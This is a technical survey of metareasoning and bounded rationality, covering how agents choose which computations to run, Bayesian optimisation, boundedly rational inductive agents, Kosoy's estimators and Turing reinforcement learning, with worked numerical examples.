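A designer might settle for less than the best program and look for the best policy for choosing computations in one kind of decision. Even this is usually too hard. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, study three cases that most practical systems would have to handle:

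- Dividing thinking time among several problems, with a method for each that gives better answers the longer it runs, is NP-complete. No known method solves every problem of this kind in polynomial time, and most researchers believe that none exists.
- Dividing thinking time among the actions in a single decision is at least as hard, even when evaluating each action is extremely simple.
- Choosing a limited number of computations to find out which state the world is in is also at least that hard under a natural restriction. Without the restriction it is PSPACE-hard, which most researchers believe to be harder still.

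Hay and colleagues describe a small problem in which an agent may simulate pulls on several slot machines before it makes one real pull. The agent's belief state is the number of simulated wins and losses on each machine. There are about 131 million possible belief states with five machines and up to 24 simulated pulls, and about 1.8 trillion with ten machines and the same limit.

*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) reports a proof by Lin and others that, for a general class of problems, choosing computations optimally is harder than solving the original problem. A good reasoner that also metareasons perfectly may therefore do worse than one that doesn't metareason at all, because it uses more computation to reach the same action. Sezener adds that a little metareasoning can work better than either perfect metareasoning or none. The practical methods all aim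 for this limited amount.

### One step ahead, or one action at a time

The simplest approximation is the one-step rule, which values each computation as if it were the last. Callaway and colleagues give numbers for the tornado example, where this rule stops too soon. Evacuating a city incurs a loss of 1, and failing to evacuate a city that the tornado seriously damages incurs a loss of 20. Before running any simulations, the emergency manager assigns a probability of 0.1 to serious damage. Leaving people in place therefore has an expected loss of 2, compared with 1 for evacuating, so she should evacuate.

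One reassuring simulation would lower her credence to 0.05 and the expected loss of staying to 1, the same as for evacuating, so a single simulation is worth nothing to her. A second reassuring result would lower her credence to 1/30 and the expected loss of staying to 0.67, which is 0.33 less than for evacuating. The probability of two reassuring results is 0.855, so the pair is worth about 0.29. Under the one-step rule, she would run neither simulation, even if simulations were free.

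Hay and colleagues proposed a less short-sighted rule, called the blinkered rule. For each action, the agent plans as far ahead as necessary but considers only the computations that bear on that action, and it treats the best alternative as fixed. Applied to one city, the rule finds the value of the pair of simulations. It also splits the problem with five slot machines into five separate problems, each with only 325 belief states for a given alternative. The rule's weakness is that it assumes each computation bears on only one action. In route planning, for example, learning about one road changes the value of every route that uses it.

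### A formula for how long to think

Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, deal with the regress by solving the choice of how long to think in advance, as a formula. Working out the answer in a particular case then takes a small, constant amount of time, which they include in the calculation. They divide the total time into three parts,

t = tₑ + tₘ + tₘₘ,

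where tₑ is the time spent solving the problem, tₘ is the time spent planning how to solve it, and tₘₘ is the time needed to work out the division.

Their simplest case has no planning. A doctor uses a program whose answer improves the longer it runs, while delay harms the patient. The utility of running it for time tₑ is

1 − e^(−k·tₑ) − c·(tₑ + tₘₘ),

where k is the rate at which the answer improves and c is the harm per second of delay. The doctor should stop when the improvement per second has fallen to c, which happens at tₑ = ln(k/c)/k. Horvitz and Breese take k = 0.1 and tₘₘ = 0.01 seconds. If c is 0.04, the program should run for 9.16 seconds, for a utility of 0.23. If delay does twice as much harm, it should run for only 2.23 seconds, and the utility drops to 0.02. When c is as large as k, the doctor should act immediately.

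Planning can raise k. Suppose the program aims to reach 90% of the value of a full answer as soon as possible, k starts at 0.1, and each second of planning adds 0.05 to k. Without planning, the program takes 23.0 seconds. It finishes soonest if it plans for 4.8 seconds and then works for 6.8, for a total of 11.6 seconds. If each second of planning added only 0.004 to k, any planning would make the total time longer.

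The arithmetic takes little effort because somebody has already measured how fast the method improves its answers and how much planning helps. Such measurements are reasonable for a diagnostic program that sees thousands of similar cases. The smooth curve also matters because a computation of one remote digit of pi may give no information until it produces the digit, so the bettor could not stop partway with most of the benefit.

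### Learning the value of a computation from practice

Callaway and colleagues replaced the fixed formula with a policy learned from practice, which they called Bayesian metalevel policy search. They observed that, if thinking more never makes the decision worse on average, the benefit of the best series of computations lies between the benefit of the next computation alone and the benefit of perfect information, both of which are easier to calculate. Their policy scores a computation by taking a weighted average of these two benefits and the benefit of perfect information about only the facts that the computation bears on. It then subtracts a multiple of the computation's cost. The program learns the weights by trying different values on practice problems before anyone uses it for a real decision.

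They tested the policy in 2018 on three problems. In the first, the agent predicts which of two outcomes will happen, gaining 1 point if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. It can first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, each of which subtracts a fixed penalty from its score. The learned policy came within 5.2% of the best possible result at every penalty tested and did about 20% better than the one-step rule on average. The exact values of the computations show why the policy's weights have to depend on the penalty. When the penalty was 0.001, the value of perfect information carried the most weight. When it was 0.1, the one-step benefit alone predicted the value of a computation, because further computations were seldom worth the penalty.

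The second test used two to five machines in the slot-machine problem that Hay and colleagues had introduced. The table gives the average payoff minus the cost of the simulated pulls.

| Policy | Average net payoff |
|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.6596 |
| Blinkered rule | 0.6559 |
| Learned policy | 0.6535 |
| One-step rule | 0.60 |
| Deep Q-network (a general-purpose learning system) | 0.58 |
| Always run every simulation allowed | 0.20 |

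The blinkered rule from 2012 therefore still did slightly better on the kind of problem it was designed for. The learned policy did better in the third test, where the agent planned a path through a branching tree. Each point in the tree had a hidden reward of +1 or −1, and the agent could give up some of its score to reveal rewards before it set out. The learned policy earned 0.392 per step, compared with 0.368 for a version of the blinkered rule adapted to trees and 0.307 for the one-step rule. An agent that revealed everything lost 1.74 per step. Callaway and colleagues could calculate the best possible policy only for trees two or three levels deep, where it earned 0.373 and the learned policy earned 0.367.

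They also tested whether metareasoning was worth the time it took. In the tornado scenario, the manager has 24 hours and either 10 or 30 cities to consider, and each simulation takes between 15 minutes and a day. The learned policy took about 1 to 3 milliseconds to choose the next simulation. Even when the researchers counted each choice as taking 3.6 seconds, the choices used up at most one simulation's worth of time, and the policy led to better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly over the cities. However, the scenario is hypothetical, and the comparison leaves out training time. The method also requires an exact model of what each computation might reveal, and the computation needed to calculate the benefit of perfect information exactly grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities.

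Researchers have since applied the same idea to language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model for how much its written reasoning raised the probability it gave to the correct answer, minus a penalty for length. They trained two small models, now several generations old, on questions about science, mathematics, logic and common sense. The larger one scored 63.5% with an average of 146 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning, while training that rewarded only correct answers gave 61.9% with 215 tokens. Only the difference in length is larger than the margin of error. It is less clear that the model learned when to think. The smaller model's reasoning was 50% shorter on easy questions than on hard ones, compared with 34% when only correct answers were rewarded,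 but the larger model's was 36% shorter under both kinds of training. De Sabbata and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Arora and Zanette, who took models already trained to write long chains of reasoning and shortened their work on mathematics by adding a penalty for length to a reward for verified answers. In both cases the designers did the optimising during training, using questions whose correct answers they already had.

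### Simulated play

Researchers have also tested the value of a computation in game-playing programs. In Monte Carlo tree search, a program estimates how good a move is by simulating many ways the game might continue. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, stress that the program already has a complete description of the game. Its uncertainty about the best move is logical uncertainty, because it comes only from computations the program has not done.

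The usual method for choosing simulations, UCT, treats simulated rewards as if they were real. It tends to avoid moves that look bad, although losing a simulated game does no harm and may be informative. Hay and colleagues chose the first move of each simulation by its estimated effect on the final decision and left the rest to UCT. Sezener reports that this small change improved on plain UCT. He thinks the method's main shortcoming is that it assumes each first move has a fixed value, when a move's value depends on how well the program will choose afterwards.

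Sezener and Dayan illustrate this with two rooms, one with two boxes of money and the other with five. A player picks a room and then one box in it. Suppose each box is equally likely to hold $0 or $100. If the player must pick a box blindly, both rooms are worth $50. If she can look inside all the boxes in the room before picking one, the first room is worth $75 and the second about $97. A program that expects to think again after its first move should therefore prefer moves that leave it more options. Sezener and Dayan calculate a move's value in two ways, first assuming the program will do no more thinking and then assuming it will resolve every uncertainty. The true value lies between the two.

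Sezener and Dayan tested search rules based on these values against UCT and several of its rivals. One test used a branching tree with 128 end points of unknown value, where a move led to the intended branch three times in four. When the end points had related values, the rule that assumed no further thinking chose the best first moves, but the comparison was uneven because only this rule used the relations. When the values were unrelated, it did about as well as a Bayesian version of UCT, and both beat the others. In the other test, peg solitaire on a four-by-four board with nine pegs, the same rule left the fewest pegs when simulations were scarce. The rule that assumed full further thinking tied for the best result when they were plentiful. Both rules take a lot of calculation, so Sezener and Dayan recommend them mainly for problems where each simulation also takes a lot of computation.

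### Searching for the maximum of a costly function

The most familiar practical example of an objective directing computation is Bayesian optimisation, a method for maximising a function that is slow to evaluate. Suppose a designer wants the turbine blade with the highest efficiency score, and a simulator takes a day to score each shape. The simulator is deterministic and she has its source code, so the score of an untried shape is a logical fact.

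She starts with credences about all the scores, usually in the form of a Gaussian process. In this model, the credence for each score follows a bell curve, and similar shapes tend to have similar scores. Each run narrows the curves for the shapes near the one she tried. She then has to choose the next shape, and a common rule is to pick the one with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far. If that score is b, and an untried shape has a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its expected improvement is

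EI = (μ − b) · Φ(z) + σ · φ(z), with z = (μ − b)/σ,

where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z.

Suppose the best score so far is 10 and three shapes remain.

| Shape | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 10 | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.2 | 0.5 | 66% | 0.32 |
| B | 9 | 3 | 37% | 0.76 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 5% | 0.06 |

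For B, z is −1/3, so Φ(z) is 0.37, φ(z) is 0.38, and the expected improvement is −1 × 0.37 + 3 × 0.38, or about 0.76 using the unrounded values. She should run B next. It will probably score below 10, but if it beats 10, it may do so by a wide margin. A is more likely to beat 10, but only by a small margin. C's score is as uncertain as B's, but C would need a very lucky result to beat 10.

Now suppose B scores 11.4, and A and C are too different from B for this to change her credences about them. A's expected improvement falls to about 0.001 and C's to about 0.018. C now ranks above A because A has almost no chance of beating 11.4. If a day of computing is worth more than 0.018 to her, she should stop and build B.

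Expected improvement is the value of a computation for someone who may choose only among shapes she has already run. If she could also build an untried shape, she would initially favour A, whose expected score is 10.2. Running A would then be worth 0.12 and running B 0.69. Statisticians call this second rule, which allows for untried shapes, the knowledge gradient. Sezener and Dayan note that it is equivalent to the value of computation in problems such as the slot machines, where no action changes which actions are available later.

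A different objective would direct her to different computations. If she wanted to know the average score of the three shapes, and her credences about the scores were independent, running C would be as useful as running B because their standard deviations are equal. Probabilistic numerics applies this approach to calculations such as integrals, which are averages over infinitely many points. With a fixed Gaussian process, the uncertainty left after a run depends on which points the reasoner has evaluated, not on their values. She could therefore plan all her runs for the average in advance, whereas in a search for the maximum, each result may change which run she chooses next.

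The regress does little harm here. Finding the shape with the highest expected improvement is another search for a maximum, but each evaluation takes a fraction of a second instead of a day, and a rough answer is enough. A common application is automated machine learning, in which a program searches for the learning method and settings that suit a dataset and has to train a model to test each candidate. Hüllermeier and colleagues report that some of these tools first try methods that did well on earlier data, and that one determines automatically when to stop exploring and re-examine its best candidates. They doubt that existing tools do any of this in a provably optimal way.

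### When nobody can list the computations

In all of these tests, someone had listed the possible computations beforehand. There were five slot machines, 30 cities or 128 end points, and the agent had credences about what each computation might reveal. Bayesian optimisation allows infinitely many shapes, but they all belong to one family described by a few numbers.

A reasoner who wants to settle a theorem has no such list. She could try to prove any lemma that might help, and an alphabet of 50 symbols already gives about 10³⁴ strings of 20 symbols. Some searches for a proof never end, and Turing showed that there is no general method for telling which ones. She also can't rely on similar statements having similar truth values, since a statement and its negation may differ by a single symbol. The turbine designer avoids this difficulty by ignoring the logic. She has the simulator's source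 code, but she updates her credences only on the results of her runs.

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to every statement, including statements about its own later probabilities, so it could in principle supply the missing ones. But its probabilities are reliable only in the long run, and computing them would take far longer than most of the proofs they might help to choose. In the tornado scenario, by contrast, metareasoning was worthwhile because choosing a simulation took milliseconds and running one took at least 15 minutes.

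Learned policies have a different limitation, because their designers need practice problems that resemble the real one. Designers can plausibly find these for routine proofs, but nobody knows which earlier problems an open conjecture resembles.

A mathematician might still make a short list of ten promising lemmas, allow an hour for each, and assign a rough credence that each is true and would help. She could then use the methods for slot machines to choose where to start, though most of her skill would have gone into picking the ten lemmas.

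## Theories that judge beliefs by the decisions they lead to

A mathematician who chooses among ten lemmas has to combine her credences about them with how useful each one is to her. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) report in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that an agent cannot do this in general just by taking credences from a logical inductor and choosing the action with the highest expected utility. Garrabrant pointed out the reason in 2017. To compare two actions, the agent has to know what would happen if it took each one, but it will take only one of them. If its credences wrongly imply that a good action is worthless, it never takes that action, so nothing corrects the mistake.

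An agent that sometimes acted at random would learn the results of actions it otherwise wouldn't take. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that randomness can repair the approach, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require it. Their own theory judges an agent by the rewards it gets and does not use credences in statements.

### Recommendations and promises

In this theory, an agent makes an endless series of decisions. In each round it sees a finite list of options, picks one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It aims for the highest reward in the current round, regardless of the effect on later rounds. The theory doesn't define what reward the agent would have received for the other options.

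Oesterheld and colleagues consider two kinds of problem. In the first, one option pays 0.6 for certain and the other pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Under the standard theory, the agent should compute the digit, as Savage's bettor should. If that is infeasible and nobody can predict the digit better than chance, the sensible choice is to take the 0.6.

In the second, called the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the safe option pays 1/2. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program picks the safe option in this decision, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent is logically omniscient and always picks the better option. If it knows it will pick the safe option, the risky one is worth 1, so it picks the risky one. If it knows it will pick the risky option, that option is worth 0, so it picks the safe one. Either way, it doesn't do what it knew it would do, so no such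 agent can exist.

To avoid this, the theory has the agent output only a choice and an estimate eₜ of the reward it will receive in round t. A hypothesis is a program that also outputs a choice, called its recommendation, and an estimate, called its promise and written hₜ. The agent considers a fixed set of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time limit.

The first requirement is that the agent does not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If rₜ is the reward in round t, then

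(1/T) · Σ (eₜ − rₜ), summed over rounds 1 to T,

must end up at or below 0, give or take any margin, as T grows.

The second requirement concerns hypotheses that predict a higher reward than the agent estimates. The agent counts as rejecting a hypothesis in any round where hₜ > eₜ. It can test the hypothesis by taking the option the hypothesis recommends. The hypothesis's record is the sum of rₜ − hₜ over all the tests so far. The agent may reject a hypothesis infinitely often only if this record falls without limit, so it has to keep testing the hypothesis, and the rewards have to keep falling short of the predictions.

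An agent could meet either requirement alone and still choose badly. If it always estimated 0, it would never overestimate, and if it always estimated 1, it would never reject a hypothesis, because no promise can exceed 1. The second requirement raises estimates to what reliable hypotheses promise, and the first requires the agent to earn the rewards it estimates. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent that meets both a boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA.

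### Two hypotheses and a digit of pi

To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids its promise, or all its wealth if that is less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward. Each hypothesis also receives allowances that add up to infinity over time, but the average amount handed out per round shrinks to zero.

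Suppose that in every round the agent can take a sure 0.6 or bet on a new remote binary digit of pi. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing if it is 0. One hypothesis, Sure, recommends the sure option and promises 0.6. The other, Digit, recommends the bet and promises 0.9. Each hypothesis starts with a wealth of 1 and receives an allowance of 0.1/n in round n. Suppose also that the first three digits the agent bets on are 1, 0 and 0.

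| Round | Digit's bid | Sure's bid | Agent takes | Reward | Digit's wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | the bet | 1 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.60 | the bet | 0 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.60 | the sure option | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| 4 to 31 | 0.38, rising to just under 0.60 | 0.60 | the sure option | 0.60 each time | 0.603 |
| 32 | 0.603 | 0.60 | the bet | 0 | 0.003 |

After three tests, Digit's record is 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.9, or −1.7. It can't afford to win again until about round 12,700. A bet pays 0.5 on average, but Digit has to bid more than 0.6 to win, so its tests lose money in the long run and only the allowance pays for more. The agent keeps testing Digit forever, but so rarely that the tests hardly affect the agent's average reward.

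Suppose the sure option now pays 0.4 and Digit promises 0.49. Digit's tests yield 0.5 on average, so its record rises without limit, and a BRIA may reject it only finitely often. After some round, the agent's estimates therefore never fall below 0.49, and because it can't overestimate, its average reward must also reach 0.49. If it can't predict the digits, it must take the bet in at least nine rounds out of ten. A hypothesis that promises 0.499 raises this to 99 out of 100. So the agent learns to value an unpredictable digit at its average, although it holds no credence about any digit. The argument assumes that the rounds in which the agent tests Digit are independent of the digits.

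### Guaranteed and unpredictable payoffs

The main theorems follow from the same reasoning. Suppose that in every round an efficient program can find an option and compute a reward that the option is guaranteed to give. A BRIA's average reward then ends up at least as high as the average of these guaranteed rewards, because a hypothesis can recommend the option and promise exactly that reward, and the option always delivers it. Oesterheld and colleagues interpret this as protection against schemes that extract money from an agent. The result also implies that, in the adversarial offer, the agent learns to take the safe option in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

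A second theorem covers options whose payoffs are fixed by computation but look random. If no rule within a BRIA's computing limits can pick out rounds where the payoffs average more or less than some mean, the BRIA learns to earn at least that mean. Similarly, when the options are real lotteries whose expected payoffs an efficient program can work out, a BRIA does at least as well as someone who always takes the best lottery. In simple cases, the criterion therefore implies expected utility maximisation, which the standard theory assumes.

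A BRIA needs only slightly more time than its hypotheses. If they run in time g(t), it runs in g(t) · q(t), where q can grow arbitrarily slowly. A logical inductor takes far longer than its traders, so its theorem about patternless sequences may not cover the 2ⁿth digits of pi. A BRIA's running time is low enough that those digits plausibly count as unpredictable, and Oesterheld and colleagues use them as their example.

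The agent needs the extra time, provided it often has a real choice and estimates less than 1. If it ran as fast as its hypotheses, one hypothesis could simulate the agent, recommend an option the agent was not going to pick, and promise 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it.

Without the promises, an agent that followed whichever hypothesis had earned the highest rewards could prefer a worse policy to a better one. Suppose the agent sometimes chooses between payments of 0.2 and 0.4, and sometimes between 0.6 and 0.9. One policy always takes the larger payment. Another takes the smallest payment above 0.5, or the largest if none is above 0.5. If the agent happens to test the first policy only on the low-paying choices and the second only on the high-paying ones, the first earns 0.4 per round and the second 0.6, so the worse policy looks better. With promises,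 the first policy would promise 0.4 and 0.9 in the two kinds of round and earn those amounts, so the agent would have to heed it.

These guarantees hold only in the long run, as they do for logical inductors. A BRIA must eventually bet sensibly on digits of pi, but need not do so at first. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could specify the best way to spend ten hours of computer time on any given problem, or the right odds for Goldbach's conjecture. Bounded optimality does aim to define the best use of a given machine, but the best program is generally hard to find, whereas the auction is a fully specified procedure.

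### Two such agents in a game

When two BRIAs play a game against each other, each is part of the other's environment. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get 2/3 if they both cooperate and 1/3 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. Each player can guarantee itself 1/3 by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that two BRIAs can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each player more than it can guarantee itself, including mutual cooperation in this game. No BRIA ends up with less than its guaranteed amount on average.

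This result is surprising because a BRIA considers only the present round's reward, so it can't be cooperating to avoid later punishment. The proof relies on choosing when the players test hypotheses. Suppose the players cooperate in 90% of rounds and always estimate their reward at 0.5. In the remaining rounds, one player tests an option while the other plays whatever hurts the tester most. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a reward of 0.9 is tested only in those rounds, where defecting yields 1/3. Its record falls without limit, so the player may keep rejecting it.

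This is a strange way to learn, because defecting in an ordinary round might have earned 1 and the player never finds out. A hypothesis that recommends cooperating and promises 0.6 fails its tests in the same way, although cooperating earns 2/3 in the ordinary rounds. Promises remove one kind of bias in testing, but the criterion still allows the tests to fall in unrepresentative rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues could answer that there is no fact about what an untaken option would have earned. Still, the theorem shows only that some pairs of BRIAs cooperate, and other pairs may settle close to mutual defection.

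Most theories of repeated choice use regret, the utility an agent loses compared with a stated reference policy. Oesterheld and colleagues reject the usual version, which compares the agent's reward with what a different option would have paid if everything else had stayed the same. Their counterexample is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which the payoffs depend on a prediction of the agent's choice. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option 1. Option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and option 2 always pays p/4 more than that. An agent that always takes option 1 receives 3/4, but its regret is 1/4 because option 2 would have paid 1. An agent that always takes option 2 receives only 1/4 and has no regret. In general the regret is p²/4, so an agent that minimises regret always takes option 2 and earns the lowest possible reward, while a BRIA learns to take option 1.

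### Estimates scored on a whole class of questions

Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, began from the other half of the problem, the probabilities. In her example, a car drives past with the number plate 7614829, and a friend bets at 10 to 1 that the number isn't prime. About 6% of numbers of that size are prime. This one is odd and not divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, for a result of about 22%. A stake of $1 then has an expected gain of 0.22 × 10 − 0.78, or $1.42, so the bet is a good one. (The number is 271 × 28,099, so the friend wins.)

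The 22% can't be the frequency with which 7614829 is prime. Kosoy makes sense of it by scoring a method on many questions of the same kind. A problem consists of a yes-or-no question about strings of symbols and a rule for drawing strings at random, with a number k that sets the size of the problem. An estimator P reads a string x and outputs a number within a time polynomial in k. Let χ(x) be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. P is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

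E[(P(x) − χ(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − χ(x))²] + ε(k),

where E is the average over the random strings and ε(k) is an error that shrinks very fast as k grows.

Reporting one's actual probability minimizes expected squared error. If 22% of the answers are yes and nothing else is predictable, a program that always outputs 0.22 has an average error of 0.172, compared with 0.22 for one that always outputs 0 and 0.25 for one that always outputs 0.5. The number plate example illustrates only the limits of mental arithmetic, because computers can test for primes in polynomial time, so an optimal estimator for that question would nearly always be right. Cryptography supplies better examples. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, they can be used to build questions for which always answering 1/2 is optimal.

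Kosoy proves that optimal estimators behave much like probabilities. Among the strings to which an estimator gives about 70%, about 70% have the answer yes, as long as such strings aren't too rare. If two properties exclude each other, the sum of their estimators is an optimal estimator for "one or the other". More generally, for two properties, dividing the estimator for "both" by the estimator for one of them gives the conditional probability of the other, again if the condition isn't too rare. If the properties are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't help a fast program estimate the other, multiplying their estimators gives an optimal estimator for "both".

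Proving that an estimator is optimal is usually hard, because it requires showing that no fast program does better. But one general construction works whenever a program can generate random questions together with roughly correct answers. For instance, someone who multiplies two large primes knows whether the smaller one ends in 3, but working this out from the product alone seems to be hard. The construction generates many such questions, runs every short program on them for a limited time, and keeps the one with the smallest total squared error. It then uses that program to answer the original question.

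This is a narrower goal than assigning a probability to every sentence of arithmetic. A primality test can settle a bet on whether 7614829 is prime, but a bet that no odd number is perfect (equal to the sum of its smaller divisors) might never be settled, because no finite search can confirm it. Kosoy doubts that such statements have meaningful probabilities, and she returned to that doubt in her later argument with Demski.

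### An agent that owns a computer

In 2019 Kosoy outlined Turing reinforcement learning, which describes an agent that, unlike an estimator, has goals. Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn from rewards. Kosoy's agent is also connected to a computer on which it can run any program for a limited time, and it chooses which programs to run and when. It knows from the start that running the same program again will give the same answer. Its hypotheses may describe only part of the world, and may do so by referring to a program, such as "this device behaves as program P would".

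Her main argument is that such an agent can learn by thinking before it has to act. For example, a lock might display a new number once a month and give a reward if the agent enters the right reply within a minute. The right reply is the output of a program P₁, which is short but takes an hour to run. A second program P₂ always produces the same output in a second, but is very long.

1. After a fairly small number of months, the agent can learn the hypothesis H₁, that the right reply is the output of P₁. Few hypotheses are that simple, so a little evidence is enough to single it out. But H₁ earns the agent nothing, because P₁ finishes too late.
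2. The hypothesis H₂, that the right reply is the output of P₂, would earn the reward. But H₂ is one of an enormous number of equally complicated hypotheses, and learning it from the lock alone would take far too many months.
3. Between attempts the computer is idle. The agent can run P₁ about 700 times a month, compare the results with those of P₂, and learn the purely mathematical claim M, that the two programs agree.
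4. H₁ and M together imply H₂, so the agent can now answer the lock in time.

Kosoy expects to be able to prove that an agent can exploit a mathematical claim combined with a physical hypothesis once it has run enough programs to learn the first and made enough observations to learn the second. She had not worked out the details. In the example, the agent saves months of observation but doesn't save effort, because M is as complicated as P₂ and finding it among its rivals may take a vast number of runs. The exchange is worthwhile only if the agent has a great deal of free time.

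### Three standards for an agent with a computer

Kosoy now calls such agents metacognitive. In *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, a survey of her research programme, she gives two reasons for studying them, which are to get stronger guarantees about regret and to address the problem of traps, mistakes that an agent can never undo. Suppose that in one world action A leads to a reward of −1 forever and action B to +1 forever, while in another world the rewards are swapped. No agent can have low regret in both, because it learns which world it is in only after making an irreversible choice.

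Even without traps, a short description doesn't guarantee fast learning. If a game gives a reward only when the agent enters the right password of 20 binary digits, the agent needs about half a million guesses on average, although the password contains just 20 bits. So a reasonable standard must account for what the agent could feasibly have found out.

Suppose Savage's bettor wins $1 for correctly naming a decimal digit of pi and can compute it for 5 cents. How well she must do depends on whom or what she is compared with. Compared with someone who has no computer, she does well enough by guessing, which wins 10 cents on average. Compared with a logically omniscient agent, she should always win the full dollar without paying for computation. A metacognitive regret bound compares her with the best policy for using the computer, which is to pay the 5 cents and give the right answer, for a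 net 95 cents. Kosoy argues that the first standard is too weak to be interesting, the second is usually impossible to meet, and the third doesn't reduce to either.

She has also sketched how such an agent might deal with traps. Working out the best policy given all its uncertainty about the world may be too slow to be practical. But the agent can simulate what it expects to see after various histories, and may discover a simple regularity in the simulations, such as a short rule for telling which actions are safe. It then acts on the rule. The guarantee is that if a useful regularity exists at some point, the agent uses it.

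These ideas are much less finished than the theory of estimators, which has full proofs. Kosoy's notes define metacognitive agents and what it would mean for one to improve its own way of learning. She says that an efficient learning algorithm probably exists for sufficiently small hypotheses. She also conjectures that, whatever true regularity such an agent has learned, there is a further true regularity it couldn't have reached just by adding a finite number of facts to the first. She thinks this is very probable but says she has not proved it.

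### Whether logic needs a standard of its own

Demski, who co-wrote the paper on BRIAs, has argued with Kosoy about whether advanced agents need to reason about logic at all. They agree that reward is what ultimately matters, but disagree about whether a theory should also judge an agent by how well it handles mathematical statements.

Demski's case begins with prediction, which seems central to intelligence because an agent that only watches can still learn a great deal about a situation before it first has to act in it. An agent could instead learn from reward alone, by trying out strategies and keeping the ones that earn the most reward, without being judged on how well it predicts its observations. Prediction is a different task from earning reward, but it gives plentiful feedback and somehow improves the agent's performance on the task it cares about. Demski thinks logic relates to prediction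 as prediction relates to reward, because an agent that reasons can learn about a situation it has never observed.

Demski uses chess as an example. A newcomer can learn the rules from a short explanation. After that, she is limited by thinking time rather than experience, and she can improve by playing through positions in her head. A good theory should explain why this works. It also shouldn't require someone to give her a long series of specially chosen practice games, since finding relevant practice is part of what a good reasoner does. Demski suggests that agents might set themselves puzzles to strengthen their reasoning. He sees no reason to limit the puzzles to computations that are known to finish, since any such limit might exclude something useful.

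He also credits logical induction with improving the understanding of conjecture. Mathematicians seem to have sensible opinions about unproved statements, and logical induction gave the first satisfying account of what it means to form such opinions well. He concedes that it is far too slow to be how people form them, but an account of good conjecture is worth having even if it never improves a guarantee about rewards.

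Kosoy replies that prediction demonstrably helps an agent do well. A bound on regret is stated only in terms of utility, but the algorithms she uses to prove such bounds work by forming models of the world and acting on them. She knows of no comparable result for logic and is not convinced that logic has any meaningful connection with doing well. She thinks a theory should start by stating what an agent ought to achieve. Otherwise one may put logic into the algorithm simply because it seems like something a clever agent would use.

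She also doubts that proof adds anything an agent has enough computing power to use. The agent will run each program it considers for only a limited time. One might want logic for programs too slow to run, but she doesn't believe that this leads to any practical method that a simpler approach without logic couldn't match. The chess player must have learned the rules from some experience, and a question about rationality that leaves out all such experience may have no good answer. Agents that have to reason about each other's source code could likewise learn how by meeting many different opponents in turn, without proving any theorems.

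Turing reinforcement learning narrows the disagreement considerably. It explains how an agent can learn by thinking, and Demski agreed that it captures some of what he wanted. The chess player's imagined games are programs that finish, so Kosoy's agent could learn from them too. Demski proposed that an agent practise on computations it can check, then apply what it learned to those it can't. Kosoy thinks her agent could do this without formal logic.

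The remaining issue is the status of general statements such as Goldbach's conjecture. Kosoy's own example supports Demski more than it first appears to, because the claim that P₁ and P₂ agree on every input is such a statement, and no finite number of runs can establish it. Kosoy would presumably answer that the agent needs the programs to agree only on the numbers the lock will display. That is enough for the lock, but a mathematician who wants to know how far to trust a lemma has no such list of future inputs. A theory of regret is of little use to her until someone specifies which decisions will depend on the lemma.

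### Weakening expected utility as well

Logical induction made probability theory usable for bounded reasoners by weakening the Dutch book argument. Demski has asked whether the arguments for expected utility could be weakened in a similar way. He starts from the idea that the usual justifications depend on each other. The Dutch book argument for the probability axioms assumes that people bet according to expected utility, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes probabilities and concludes that anyone whose preferences satisfy four conditions acts as though maximising expected utility.

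Arguments like the Dutch book support some of those conditions. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can charge her a little for each swap and repeat the cycle until she has no money left. Other conditions are there mostly to make the proof work. Continuity, for example, is roughly the condition that a small enough change in the probabilities never reverses a strict preference. Demski would like to justify probability and utility together, using only arguments about sure losses, and hopes this would lead to a more general theory of choice. He sees concrete reason to expect, at most, a decision theory under logical uncertainty whose recommendations are consistent over time, so that nobody has to specify how long a logical inductor should run before the agent acts on it.

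A critic in the discussion doubted that copying the approach of logical induction would help much with decision theory. He argued that a weaker Dutch book argument naturally helped with logical uncertainty, because logical uncertainty is what probability theory becomes when computing power is limited. The hard problems in decision theory, he said, arise instead because the agent is part of the world it reasons about and can't treat its own action as something outside that world. He thought the same approach would produce preferences about worlds that happen to contain the agent, which is not far from what existing theory plus a logical inductor could already provide. Another participant disagreed, arguing that if the standard arguments assume unlimited computation and a view of the world from outside, re-examining them is a good way to find out what should replace them.

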